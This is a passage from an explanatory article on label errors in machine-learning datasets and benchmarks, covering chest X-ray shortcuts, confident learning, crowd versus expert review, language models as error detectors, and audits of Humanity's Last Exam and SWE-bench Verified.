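A dataset can have faults even if every label is right. In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space around a lung and makes it collapse. Doctors treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show patients who already have a drain, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), the radiologist Oakden-Rayner examined the mistakes of a model trained on ChestX-ray14 and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. He then recorded which of the test X-rays with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) showed a drain. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Four-fifths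 of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. Untreated patients are in far more danger, and a model that missed them would be of little use in an emergency department.

The Dutch road inspectors found no mistakes when they reviewed their model's errors. The radiologist had an easier task in some ways, because a drain is plainly visible and the same pattern appeared in many images. But he also needed to know that a drain is a treatment, since a programmer might have taken the tube for a sign of the disease.

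Software can help with such a search. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a program to group pneumothorax images that the model represented similarly. In the group with the most errors, 17% of patients had a drain, compared with 84% in the group with the fewest. The method found little of use in a set of bone X-rays. Somebody also still has to look at the images in each group and recognise what they have in common.

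Clinicians can also list important subgroups in advance and have the model scored on each. A hip-fracture model detected 98% of fractures overall, but 90% of those Oakden-Rayner had classed as subtle. This approach tests only the subgroups that somebody thinks to list. A radiologist who expected a model to rely on the lungs might not have thought to list images with drains.

*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that the drains also explained much of a previously observed difference between the sexes in how well models detected pneumothorax. The difference was significant with the usual mix of patients, but not after the researchers balanced the data so that drains were equally common in men and women.

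Neither study shows that a model retrained on more untreated patients would detect their collapsed lungs. Researchers are still working around the problem. ChestX-ray14 has unverified labels and includes patients X-rayed after treatment, so *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeated its main test on a second collection, in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax.

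## Image and text labels flagged by algorithms and checked by people

In several of the medical studies, software chose which images the experts would see, for example through active label cleaning. Researchers also use software to select everyday photographs and text for people to check, often crowd workers. Some have also had people review items that the software did not flag, which shows how many errors the software misses.

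### How confident learning flags a label

Cleanlab, the program that relabelled the knee X-rays, uses a method introduced in *Confident Learning* (2019). The method needs only the existing labels and a model's predicted probabilities. These probabilities must be out-of-sample, meaning that the model hasn't trained on the example it is predicting, because a model can memorise wrong labels. Developers can divide the data into five parts, train the model on four and have it predict labels for the fifth. Repeating this with each part held out in turn gives every example an out-of-sample probability for each category.

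Suppose there are eight photographs, four labelled "dog" and four labelled "fox".

| Photograph | Label | Probability of dog | Probability of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dog | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| B | Dog | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| C | Dog | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| D | Dog | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| E | Fox | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| F | Fox | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| G | Fox | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| H | Fox | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The software first sets a threshold for each category, which is the average probability the model gives that category across the examples labeled with it. The threshold is (0.97 + 0.91 + 0.82 + 0.10)/4 = 0.70 for dogs and 0.60 for foxes. Because the model gives lower probabilities on average for foxes, a photograph needs a lower probability to count as a fox than as a dog.

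A photograph counts as a likely dog or a likely fox if its probability for that category reaches the threshold. If it reaches both thresholds, the higher probability decides. The result is a table of suspected confusions:

| | Likely dog | Likely fox |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "dog" | 3 | 1 |
| Labelled "fox" | 1 | 2 |

Photograph D is the suspected fox among the dogs, and H is the suspected dog among the foxes. G doesn't count as either because, although the model rates "dog" as slightly more likely, 0.55 is below the threshold of 0.70.

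Because G dropped out, the second row adds up to three instead of four, so the software scales it up to 1.33 likely dogs and 2.67 likely foxes. The estimated number of wrong labels is then 1 + 1.33 = 2.33 out of eight, or 29%.

Finally, the software ranks the photographs by the probability of the current label minus the highest probability of any other label. D scores −0.80, H scores −0.50 and G scores −0.10. With about two errors expected, the software flags D and H.

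In datasets with more categories, the table also shows which mistakes are common. In a three-animal example from MIT CSAIL's *Label Errors and Confident Learning*, 56 images labelled "fox" and 32 labelled "cow" count as likely dogs.

The method assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true category. Blurred images don't fit this assumption well, because people mislabel them more often. Consistent mistakes are a bigger problem. If every Arctic fox in a dataset had the label "dog", the model would learn to label Arctic foxes as dogs. Its predictions would match the wrong labels, so the software would flag none of them.

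### Ten test sets checked by crowd workers

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller applied confident learning to ten popular image, text and audio datasets. Researchers at the time knew that training labels contained errors but often treated test labels as correct.

Crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then checked the flagged items, except in the two largest collections, where they checked a random sample of them. Five workers saw each item beside clear examples of two categories, the current label and the software's suggestion, in random order. They could choose either label, both or neither. An item counted as mislabelled unless at least three of the five chose the current label. The checking cost $1,623.

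The workers confirmed an average of 51% of the flagged errors across the ten collections. The rate ranged from 15 of 100 handwritten digits to 275 of 307 sound clips. Some false alarms were unusual views of the right object, such as part of an old sewing machine, or a runway seen from inside an aeroplane. The estimated share of wrong labels averaged at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for the digits to 10% for a collection of quick drawings.

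For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 test images, or about 6%. But a majority agreed with the label the software suggested for only 1,428 of them. For the rest, both labels fitted, neither did, or the workers couldn't agree.

Correcting the test labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 existing models. But on the 1,428 images for which reviewers agreed on a new label, the order nearly reversed when the models were scored against the corrected labels instead of the originals. NASNet fell from first to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models had learned the labellers' systematic mistakes. The choice of images may also explain part of the reversal. The images were flagged because the predictions of a model called ResNet-50 differed from their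 labels, and people then accepted the predicted labels. This favours models that make similar predictions, and one version of ResNet-50 came second on the corrected labels.

### Experts and crowd workers on the same photographs

Northcutt and colleagues also had experts review 1,934 ImageNet photographs. The sample had one photograph that the software had flagged and one that it hadn't from each category, except for 66 categories with no flagged photographs, which supplied only an unflagged one. The experts were the paper's three authors, helped by an experienced data labeller, and they didn't know which photographs had been flagged. They looked up unfamiliar categories online and took an average of 67 seconds per photograph, compared with five seconds for the crowd workers.

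At least two experts reviewed each photograph, and they agreed on 77%. They settled the remaining 438 by discussion.

| Reviewers and photographs | Current label right | Suggested label right | Both fit | Neither fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, flagged | 57.9% | 24.7% | 11.1% | 6.4% |
| Experts, flagged | 58.7% | 17.7% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| Experts, unflagged | 84.0% | 3.2% | 9.1% | 3.7% |

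The crowd workers rejected 42% of flagged labels and the experts rejected 41%, but the workers' figure, in the first row, leaves out 103 photographs on which they reached no majority. The main study counted such photographs as errors, which would raise the workers' figure to 48.5%. Even matching totals would not show that the two groups rejected the same photographs.

The workers did less well at choosing a replacement. They accepted the software's suggestion more often than the experts did, and were less likely to say that neither label fitted. One photograph labelled "tick" shows a camel spider, which is neither a tick nor a true scorpion. The workers correctly rejected "tick", which a person can do without recognising a camel spider, but they accepted the software's incorrect suggestion, "scorpion".

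Northcutt and colleagues conclude that crowd workers with a well-designed interface can check labels well. That seems fair for everyday photographs. The study provides little evidence about domain experts, because the reviewers were computer scientists who looked things up, not zoologists. Their extra minute per photograph may have mattered more than any prior knowledge, and they still disagreed on almost a quarter of the photographs.

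The photographs that the software had not flagged, 89% of the test images, changed the estimate of ImageNet's errors most. If 16% of them have faulty labels, they add about 14 percentage points to the original 6%, for a total of about 20%.

That figure depends heavily on what counts as an error. In more than half of the faulty unflagged photographs, both labels fitted, for example because the picture showed two objects. The experts' results imply an error rate of about 9% if only photographs whose current label didn't fit at all count as errors. That is still well above the 6% the crowd workers had confirmed, even though the 6% included photographs that both labels fitted.

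### How many errors confident learning misses

The same results give a rough estimate that the software flagged a quarter of the ImageNet labels that the experts would have rejected (its sensitivity), or a third if photographs that both labels fitted don't count as errors. It left about 92% of the acceptable labels unflagged (its specificity). Unflagged labels were only slightly less likely to be wrong than average, with an error rate of 16% against roughly 19% overall.

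Sensitivity was no better on scanned documents. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* compares confident learning with a review of all 40,000 test pages, which found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8%. Depending on the model that supplied the probabilities, 40% to 57% of the pages flagged by confident learning had a wrong label, but the method flagged only 10.5% to 22.8% of all the wrong labels. It also underestimated the overall error rate, putting it at 2% to 6%.

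Al-Duwais, Al-Khalifa and Al-Salman (2024), in *CLEANANERCorp*, found something similar in a collection of Arabic news articles. Each of its 150,000 words has a label for whether it belongs to the name of a person, a place, an organisation or something else. Cleanlab flagged 1,945 possible errors, which the researchers checked by hand. A hired annotator then relabelled the whole collection, and the final version differed from the original on 9,605 words. Even if every flag had been right, the software would have found only about a fifth of the changes. However, some changes came from new rules that the software couldn't be expected to apply, such as treating national football teams as organisations instead of places.

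*AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) compared four error-detection methods on errors planted in about 16 collections of images, text, tables and sensor readings. Confident learning consistently came last. The researchers also removed all flagged examples from the training data, without having anyone check them, and trained new models. When they hadn't planted any errors, removing the examples that confident learning flagged cut a photograph classifier's score from 74 to 46 out of 100, and a chest X-ray classifier's from 56 to 25. The other three methods hardly changed either score. A person checking the flags could have kept the correctly labelled examples.

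Goswami and colleagues tuned the methods only lightly, and confident learning has done better in other tests. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), it did slightly better than a newer method on two sets of mild human errors, about as well at 20% random noise, and worse when 60% of the labels were wrong at random. It also required four additional rounds of training, while the newer method used a model that had already been trained.

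In many studies, people check only the items that the software flags. Goswami and colleagues point out that this measures how often the flags are right, but not how many errors the software missed. Checking a random sample of unflagged items, as was done for ImageNet, is an easy way to estimate that number.

### Language models as error detectors

Language models can look for label errors without first training on the dataset. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) tested this on four datasets whose labels record whether a short text is consistent with a source. For example, one source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for US president in 2016. The text "She is the nominee in 2016" had the label "inconsistent", although the source supports it.

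The researchers gave 640 examples to four models (GPT-4, PaLM 2, Mistral and Llama 3), worded the question four ways for each, and averaged the resulting probabilities. If the label with the highest average probability differed from the original, two authors re-examined the example without seeing either label and discussed their disagreements.

| Dataset | Models disagreed with the label | Original label wrong |
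|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| Fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

Overall, more than half of the labels the models flagged were correct. The models did best on dialogue, where about six in ten flagged labels were wrong. When the average probability the models assigned to a different label was above 95%, more than two-thirds of the original labels were wrong, so a team with little expert time could check only these high-confidence cases.

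Nahum and colleagues also recruited crowd workers, three for each of 400 examples. The crowd workers' agreement was barely better than chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.07. The two experts had a kappa of 0.49 before discussing their disagreements and 0.85 afterwards, even though their job was harder because they saw mainly disputed examples. On the disputed examples, the crowd workers' kappa was about zero.

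This result looks very different from the ImageNet one, but so were the tasks. ImageNet workers compared a photograph with sample images, which takes a few seconds, while checking whether a source supports every detail of a summary takes careful reading. The summary checkers from the crowd also had only minimal qualifications and no special training, so the result may not apply to a trained crowd. The experts' high final kappa comes from discussing their answers, which the crowd workers had no chance to do.

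Agreement between the four models was 0.52, and 0.39 on the disputed examples. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 had kappas of 0.71 and 0.75, higher than the experts' initial agreement, but these figures measure how consistently each model answered four wordings of the same question rather than agreement between separate raters.

### Correcting the training labels or the test labels

Nahum and colleagues tested the two kinds of correction separately. For training, they fine-tuned a smaller language model, which means they trained an existing model further on examples of a particular task. They automatically either flipped each training label that the language models had flagged or deleted the example, without an expert checking the changes.

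The fine-tuned model's AUROC rose by up to 4% on test labels that the experts had corrected. The gain was largest when the researchers flipped or deleted only the labels that the language models rejected with high confidence, and flipping then worked better than deleting. Flipping or deleting the same number of random examples didn't help, so the gain depended on which examples were chosen. This is good evidence that correcting training labels improved a model, but software made those corrections, and the experts' corrections were used only for testing.

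Correcting the test labels changed the models' scores even though the models stayed the same. GPT-4's AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.93. A fine-tuned model called DeBERTa fell from 0.84 to 0.80 and dropped from second place to eighth out of nine. It was trained on the original labels, so it had probably learned to repeat some of their mistakes, which the original test labels counted as correct.

GPT-4 had an advantage because it had helped choose which labels the experts reviewed, and the experts saw only disputed labels, as in the study of retinal photographs. But GPT-4o's score also rose, from 0.81 to 0.91, even though it had not helped flag the labels, so this bias can't explain the whole improvement.

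Other studies combine the effects of correcting training labels and correcting test labels. After Al-Duwais and colleagues corrected both in the Arabic news collection, a model's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses, rose from 0.83 to 0.89. They took this as a sign of better labels. In another experiment, they trained models on English text and tested them on the Arabic collection, so only the test labels changed. One model's F1 rose from 0.52 to 0.62 and another's from 0.46 to 0.48. The 0.06 gain in the first experiment could therefore have come entirely from the test labels. Nobody trained one model on the original labels and another on the corrected labels, then scored both on the same test.

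### Directing reviewers to faulty logic formulas

Some labels are hard to check because each one is a whole formula. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) re-examined two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into first-order logic, a formal notation for statements such as "for every x, if x is a dog, then x barks". Two reviewers, a PhD student and a research fellow who had both studied logic, checked 275 items from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS.

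Reviewers found wrong formulas in 42.5% of the FOLIO items and 42% of the MALLS items. GPT-4 had written the MALLS formulas, but the dataset's creators had said that people checked the test items. The FOLIO figure partly reflects how the reviewers counted. Seventy-three of the FOLIO items are stories of about six sentences each, and the reviewers counted a whole story as wrong if it had one bad sentence.

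Each reviewer worked through half of the items and then checked the other's half. They disagreed about whether the original formula was correct for 9.1% of FOLIO items and 7% of MALLS items, and discussed those items until they agreed. Since the second reviewer was checking a colleague's work, fully independent reviewers might have disagreed more.

The reviewers also judged 17.8% of the FOLIO items and 51% of the MALLS items ambiguous, meaning that the sentence could have more than one reasonable translation. A correct formula can fail a test that accepts only one reading, even if nobody has made an error.

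Three language models scored 11 to 23 percentage points higher with the corrected answers. The best, Gemma 4, rose from 51% to 74% on FOLIO. Part of the gain may come from better questions, because Brunello and colleagues also corrected the list of symbols that the models received.

To save reviewers' time on larger datasets, they had a language model judge each formula as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and propose a replacement for any it didn't accept. Reviewers would see garbled outputs first, then the uncertain cases, then the formulas judged incorrect, and finally those judged correct. This order works because Gemma rejected only about 3% of the correct formulas in FOLIO, and over 97% of the formulas it accepted were correct.

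Brunello and colleagues simulated a perfect reviewer who corrects every error they see, and calculated how many items this reviewer would have to check before 90% of the dataset was correct.

| Method | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| Original formulas, random order | 76% | 76% |
| Formulas newly written by a language model, random order | 61% | 29% |
| Model's judgements and corrections | 20% | 5% |

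The reviewer can't have produced all of this improvement. At the start, 57.5% of the FOLIO formulas were correct. Reviewing 20% of the items could raise that to at most 77.5%, so the remaining 12.5 points or more must come from replacements that the model wrote and nobody checked. In MALLS, where the reviewer sees only 5% of the items, such replacements must account for at least 27 points.

Brunello and colleagues tested the method on 213 formulas that were already correct, and the models damaged up to 5% of them. That may be acceptable when almost half of the formulas are wrong, but it would be riskier in a cleaner dataset. The researchers advise checking a small sample before using the method on a new dataset or with a new model.

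### Drifting towards a model's suggestions

The simulated reviewer also never accepts a bad suggestion, but real reviewers may. In a 2025 experiment, people who saw a language model's suggested labels tended to adopt them, which made the model's performance look much better. This tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees is called anchoring.

For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 crowd workers to label excerpts from community conversations. The main set contained 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination, with 20 possible labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism" and "not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. One group worked without help. Others saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted.

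When people weren't shown GPT-4's suggested labels, the majority chose 40% of them. When people were shown the suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the suggestions appeared. Marking the suggestions as AI-generated did not prevent this increase.

The researchers then scored GPT-4 against each set of human labels. Its average F1 was 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. A second model, Llama, went from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. A company that used the assisted labels as test data would have greatly overestimated both models.

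Agreement between annotators rose too. The share of GPT-4's proposed labels that all five people chose was 8% when they worked alone and 38% when the labels were already highlighted. A high kappa among assisted annotators may therefore mean only that they all saw the same suggestions.

The experiment doesn't prove that the suggested labels were worse. The unassisted workers often disagreed and may have overlooked labels that fitted. For example, the unassisted majority applied "basing decisions on data" to four excerpts, compared with 19 when people saw GPT-4's suggestions. No domain expert judged which number was closer to the truth. Either way, when a model is scored against labels it influenced, its score partly reflects that influence.

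GPT-4's suggestions also didn't save reviewers time. Reviewers spent 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt with the suggestions, compared with 54 without, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful. Reviewers felt more confident about the task with them.

Domain experts might hold to their own judgement more firmly, which Schroeder and colleagues recommend testing. The effect probably also depends on how plausible the suggestion is. A label such as "mistrust" is much harder to rule out than the software's advice about the teacher in the census experiment.

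### An independent first judgement

One safeguard is to have people label the data before they see a model's choices. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026), in *WhoSaidIt*, did this at the language-learning company Duolingo. Their data were short sentences in 11 languages, labeled by what each revealed about its speaker, such as age group, gender or diet. The original labeling guidelines were vague, and annotators in different languages had interpreted them differently.

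The researchers used GPT-4o to find recurring clues in samples of the old labels, and language experts turned these into more precise guidelines. "This is a vegetarian restaurant", for example, would no longer mark the speaker as a vegetarian. A language model then labelled more sentences under the new guidelines. The researchers chose a subset to relabel, with about twice as many sentences where the model disagreed with the old label as where it agreed.

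One trained annotator per language relabelled the subset before anyone considered the model's answers. A senior expert then reviewed some sentences chosen at random and some on which the model and the annotator disagreed. If the right answer remained unclear, the annotator's label stood.

Agreement between the old and new gender labels varied greatly by language, with Cohen's kappa above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.1 in English and Chinese. These figures come from a subset chosen for its disagreements, so they exaggerate the changes in the full collection. They also reflect changes in the definition as well as corrected mistakes.

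The safeguard is only partial, because GPT-4o had already influenced the guidelines, and the senior expert paid special attention to labels that a model disputed. Gao and colleagues also didn't compare their annotators with others who saw the suggestions first, so the evidence for using independent judgements comes mainly from Schroeder and colleagues, who found harm when judgements weren't independent. Working without suggestions may add little time, since Schroeder and colleagues' reviewers were no faster with them. Nahum and colleagues took a similar precaution by hiding both the original and the suggested label from their experts.

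### Revising emotion labels before retraining

*Fear Is Not Always Fear* (Öhman and Koufakou, October 2026) tested label correction with no people involved. It used three collections of English text with emotion labels: Reddit comments, film subtitles and social-media posts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol examined 180 suspicious items and 60 others for comparison, looking for labels that the text didn't support and emotions that the annotators had missed.

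The researchers applied the revisions to the suspicious training items, retrained a model for each collection three times, and left the test labels unchanged. Average F1 across the emotions changed little, rising by 0.002 for the Reddit comments and falling by 0.001 for the subtitles and 0.007 for the social-media posts. The drop for the social-media posts was much smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

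The revision could hardly have had a larger effect, because it changed only 31 of 43,410 training items from Reddit, 21 of 21,761 subtitles and 10 of 2,763 posts. Öhman and Koufakou say that a more extensive revision might still help, and that the result doesn't show the original labels were correct.

Asking one model to correct all three collections may also be a problem, because their annotators may have defined the emotions differently. On the same 2,765 social-media texts, a classifier trained on the posts found fear in 71%, while one trained on the Reddit comments found it in 8%. The two largely agreed on which texts were the most fearful, and Öhman and Koufakou attribute much of the gap to how common the fear label was in each training set. For surprise, classifiers trained on the posts and on the subtitles ranked the texts quite differently, though the comparison can't show whether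 the annotators had followed different definitions. GPT-5.6 Sol received each text and the list of possible labels, but no information about which collection the text came from. If the definitions differ, a revision that makes sense in ordinary English could move a training label away from the definition used for the test labels, and the retrained model would be marked wrong for learning it.

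## Exam questions and coding tasks that experts had already checked

People had reportedly checked the test items in MALLS, but 42% of the formulas were still wrong. Two far more widely used tests for language models are Humanity's Last Exam, with 2,500 difficult academic questions, and SWE-bench Verified, with 500 programming tasks. They give a better idea of how much expert checking misses, because the original checks were described in detail and others later reviewed the same items. Both are test data, so the later reviews show how well people detect errors, but not whether correcting training data improves a model.

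### Writing and reviewing the exam

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, created Humanity's Last Exam because leading models were scoring above 90% on older tests. Nearly 1,000 experts, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question entered the exam could also become a co-author of the paper about it.

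Before a reviewer saw a question, several language models tried to answer it, and the organisers accepted only questions that the models failed. Over 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant field then graded them and suggested improvements. In a second round, organisers and reviewers chose the questions for the exam.

The reviewers did not have to check an author's solution if doing so would take more than five minutes, and could concentrate instead on whether the question followed the guidelines. A reviewer can notice in five minutes that a question is vague or easy to look up, but can rarely check a proof or a claim about an obscure enzyme that quickly, so a wrong answer with a plausible explanation could easily get through.

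The filter also raised the share of errors among the remaining questions. Suppose that experts submit 10,000 questions and that 400 of them, or 4%, have the wrong answer on record. If the models answer 80% of the other 9,600 correctly, the filter removes 7,680 of those and leaves 1,920. The models will hardly ever make the same mistake as the expert who wrote the question, so nearly all of the 400 questions with wrong answers stay, and they make up about 17% of what is left.

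The rewards did nothing to counteract this. Authors earned money for questions that models failed and reviewers liked, and a wrong answer key guaranteed that models would fail. Most authors presumably wanted to be right, especially with their names on the paper. But a question was more likely to get into the exam if its author had made an honest mistake in the answer. The organisers later offered rewards to people who reported errors.

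### Why estimates of the error rate differ

Before release, Phan and colleagues had students from leading American universities check two samples of 200 questions by solving them in full. After the first check, they removed or revised more than 1,300 questions with problems like those the students had found. In the second, the students disagreed with 15.4% of the recorded answers. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 20%.

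FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, got a much higher figure in 2025. It found that 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions conflicted with published research. FutureHouse used both human reviewers and AI, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's makers then did their own check of biology, chemistry and health questions.

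| Who checked | Subjects | What counted against an answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam's makers | All | Disagreement after a full solution and discussion | 15.4% |
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology, text only | Published research contradicts it | 29% |
| Exam's makers | Biology, chemistry and health | Disagreement after several reviews | 18% |
| Exam's makers | Biology, chemistry and health | At least one reviewer disagrees | 25% |

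The last two rows describe the same questions. Phan and colleagues argue that most of the gap between 18% and 29% comes from how many people have to object to an answer before it counts as wrong. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed, and it showed that the answer was right. More than a quarter of the disputed questions were upheld in this way.

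But the knowledgeable reviewer could equally be the only one who sees that an answer is wrong. The process also let authors defend their questions, which they had a reason to do. So 18% may be too low, and 25% is probably too high.

Phan and colleagues add that some questions draw on their writers' laboratory experience, which outsiders can't look up. That would explain an answer with no published support. It's a weaker defence of an answer that published research contradicts, though that research can also be wrong.

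### Sorting all 2,500 questions

Zhai, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Alibaba checked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified* (2026). Outside experts first judged each question, its answer and the author's explanation. Language models also attempted each question eight times, and software compared their answers with the recorded one. Alibaba's own experts then considered both kinds of evidence and confirmed a question only if they had positive reasons to think it was clear and its answer correct.

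If a question had a fault that looked repairable, two teams of experts separately proposed corrections. Models could generate others, and the internal experts chose or combined the proposals. Corrections had to preserve what the question was meant to test. The experts confirmed 668 questions, repaired 1,143 and left 689 undecided.

The 73% includes repairs that changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, and others that fixed garbled notation. It is therefore not the share of questions with wrong answers. In computer science, 95% of the problems with the questions' wording were faulty notation or terminology.

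The models' scores give a way to estimate how many questions changed in a way that matters. Zhai and colleagues tested the models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs, and reported separate results for those whose wording or answer had changed. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, then

overall rise = share of questions changed × rise on the changed questions

| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
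|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

GPT-5.2 gained about 10 points overall and 38 on the changed questions, which implies that 26% of the questions had changed. The gains for Gemini, Claude and Grok imply the same share, and those for DeepSeek imply 29%. The experts therefore found faults they thought they could fix in the wording or answers of about a quarter of the exam questions. There may be more faults among the undecided questions.

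Zhai and colleagues summarise the overall rise as 7 to 10 points, although DeepSeek's was slightly larger. The five models kept their order, so a developer could have used the faulty exam to identify the best model, but would have underestimated all of them.

How often the experts could reach a verdict depended on the subject. Among the questions they had not confirmed, they judged 37% of the answers in mathematics and 38% in biology and medicine to be wrong. They mostly couldn't tell whether the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities were right. They attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought other people could reproduce their conclusions. Most of the reviewers had a master's degree or a doctorate in one of those fields. A historian might have settled some of the humanities questions they left open.

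### Do the models' answers inflate the rise?

Models scored better on the repaired version of the exam, but some of that improvement could be circular, because models had helped to find the faults and propose the repairs.

When several strong models failed a question, Zhai and colleagues treated that as a possible reason to recheck it. This is a sensible way to find wrong answers, but it has the same weakness as the review of disputed retinal photographs, because it misses any mistake that the models share with the question's author.

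Experts may also defer to the models that propose repairs. A model acting as a "problem-repair expert" received the question, the recorded answer and earlier models' responses, and another model chose among the proposed corrections. Experts made the final decision, and Zhai and colleagues instructed them to treat models' output as supporting evidence only. But the crowd workers in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment chose GPT-4's labels far more often when they had seen them. Experts may be tempted to do the same on difficult questions, because accepting a fluent solution is much easier than deriving one.

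One of the published repairs shows how this might happen. The question concerned speculative decoding, in which a fast model drafts the next words and a stronger model accepts or rejects them. It asked what fraction of the drafted words the second model would accept if both were the same model. The question's author had answered "less than 1", because graphics chips do the two calculations slightly differently. The reviewers changed the answer to exactly 1, which is correct in theory. But an engineer could see a fraction below 1 in practice, and exactly 1 is the answer a textbook or a language model would probably give. Other repairs are much harder to dispute. One question traced a paralysis of the nerve that moves the eye to the wrong part of the brainstem, and the reviewers corrected it to the midbrain, where that nerve begins.

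After the repairs, Grok scored 43% on the changed questions, while its overall scores imply that it got only about 24% of the unchanged questions right. Even accurate repairs would probably produce such a gap. Sound questions got into the exam only if they were too hard for early models, but easy questions could get in if their recorded answers were wrong. The undecided questions also lower the score on the unchanged questions, because some of their recorded answers are probably wrong.

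Zhai and colleagues cite the models' confidence in support of the repairs. Average confidence rose by about 2 to 11 points on questions whose faulty wording had been corrected. One would expect this increase if the questions had become clearer, but also if reviewers had reworded them to fit the models' interpretation.

The exam makers' audit provides a better check, because it relied on people who solved the questions. If 15.4% of the recorded answers are wrong, and a leading model would get 40% to 50% of those questions right once they were corrected, its score should rise by 6 to 8 points. Gemini and Claude each gained just under 8 points, so most of their rise could be real. But the calculation is too rough to rule out a point or two of circularity, and it fits the weaker models less well. Experts who had never seen a model's answer could settle this by solving a random sample of the repaired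 questions.

The exam's makers have since released a refined version called HLE-Diamond. It has 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge, according to *Intelligence Benchmarking* by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The firm now includes HLE-Diamond in its main index and lists the full exam among its older tests. Removing 60% of the questions could remove most of the errors, but only if the makers chose which questions to keep by checking their answers, not just by how hard models found them.

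### Ninety-three developers and 1,699 coding tasks

The programming tasks have a different kind of label, a set of hidden tests. Each task in SWE-bench, released in 2023, comes from a problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A language model receives the report and the project's code, and has to fix the problem. Some tests then check that the fix works, and others check that nothing else has broken. The model passes only if its code passes every test.

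A coding task's tests serve as its recorded answer, and they can be wrong even if the original programmer's solution was right. The programmer wrote them to check one solution, so they may reject others that work equally well. In one task, users complained that a program ignored one of its settings. The tests required a warning whose exact wording the programmers had agreed on later, in a discussion that the model couldn't see.

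OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such tasks. OpenAI hired 93 developers experienced in Python and gave them practice tasks that its own engineers had carefully labelled. Only those who passed could take part. They didn't necessarily know the 12 projects, but had time to study them. Three developers separately rated each of 1,699 tasks from 0 to 3 on two possible faults: an unclear description, and tests that would reject valid solutions.

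OpenAI kept the most severe of the three ratings and removed a task if that rating was 2 or more, so a single objection was enough. This rule produces more false alarms than requiring two reviewers to agree before anyone changes a label, but a false alarm only removes a usable task, and OpenAI had plenty of usable tasks. The developers found unclear descriptions in 38.3% of the tasks and unfair tests in 61.1%. Altogether, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, which left about 540, and released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

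GPT-4o solved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the verified ones. Part of the increase came from the verified set having a larger share of easy tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as we would expect if the developers had removed tasks that nobody could pass.

### What the second review found

By early 2026 the best models were solving about 80% of the verified tasks and improving only slowly. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from faults in the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's review of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

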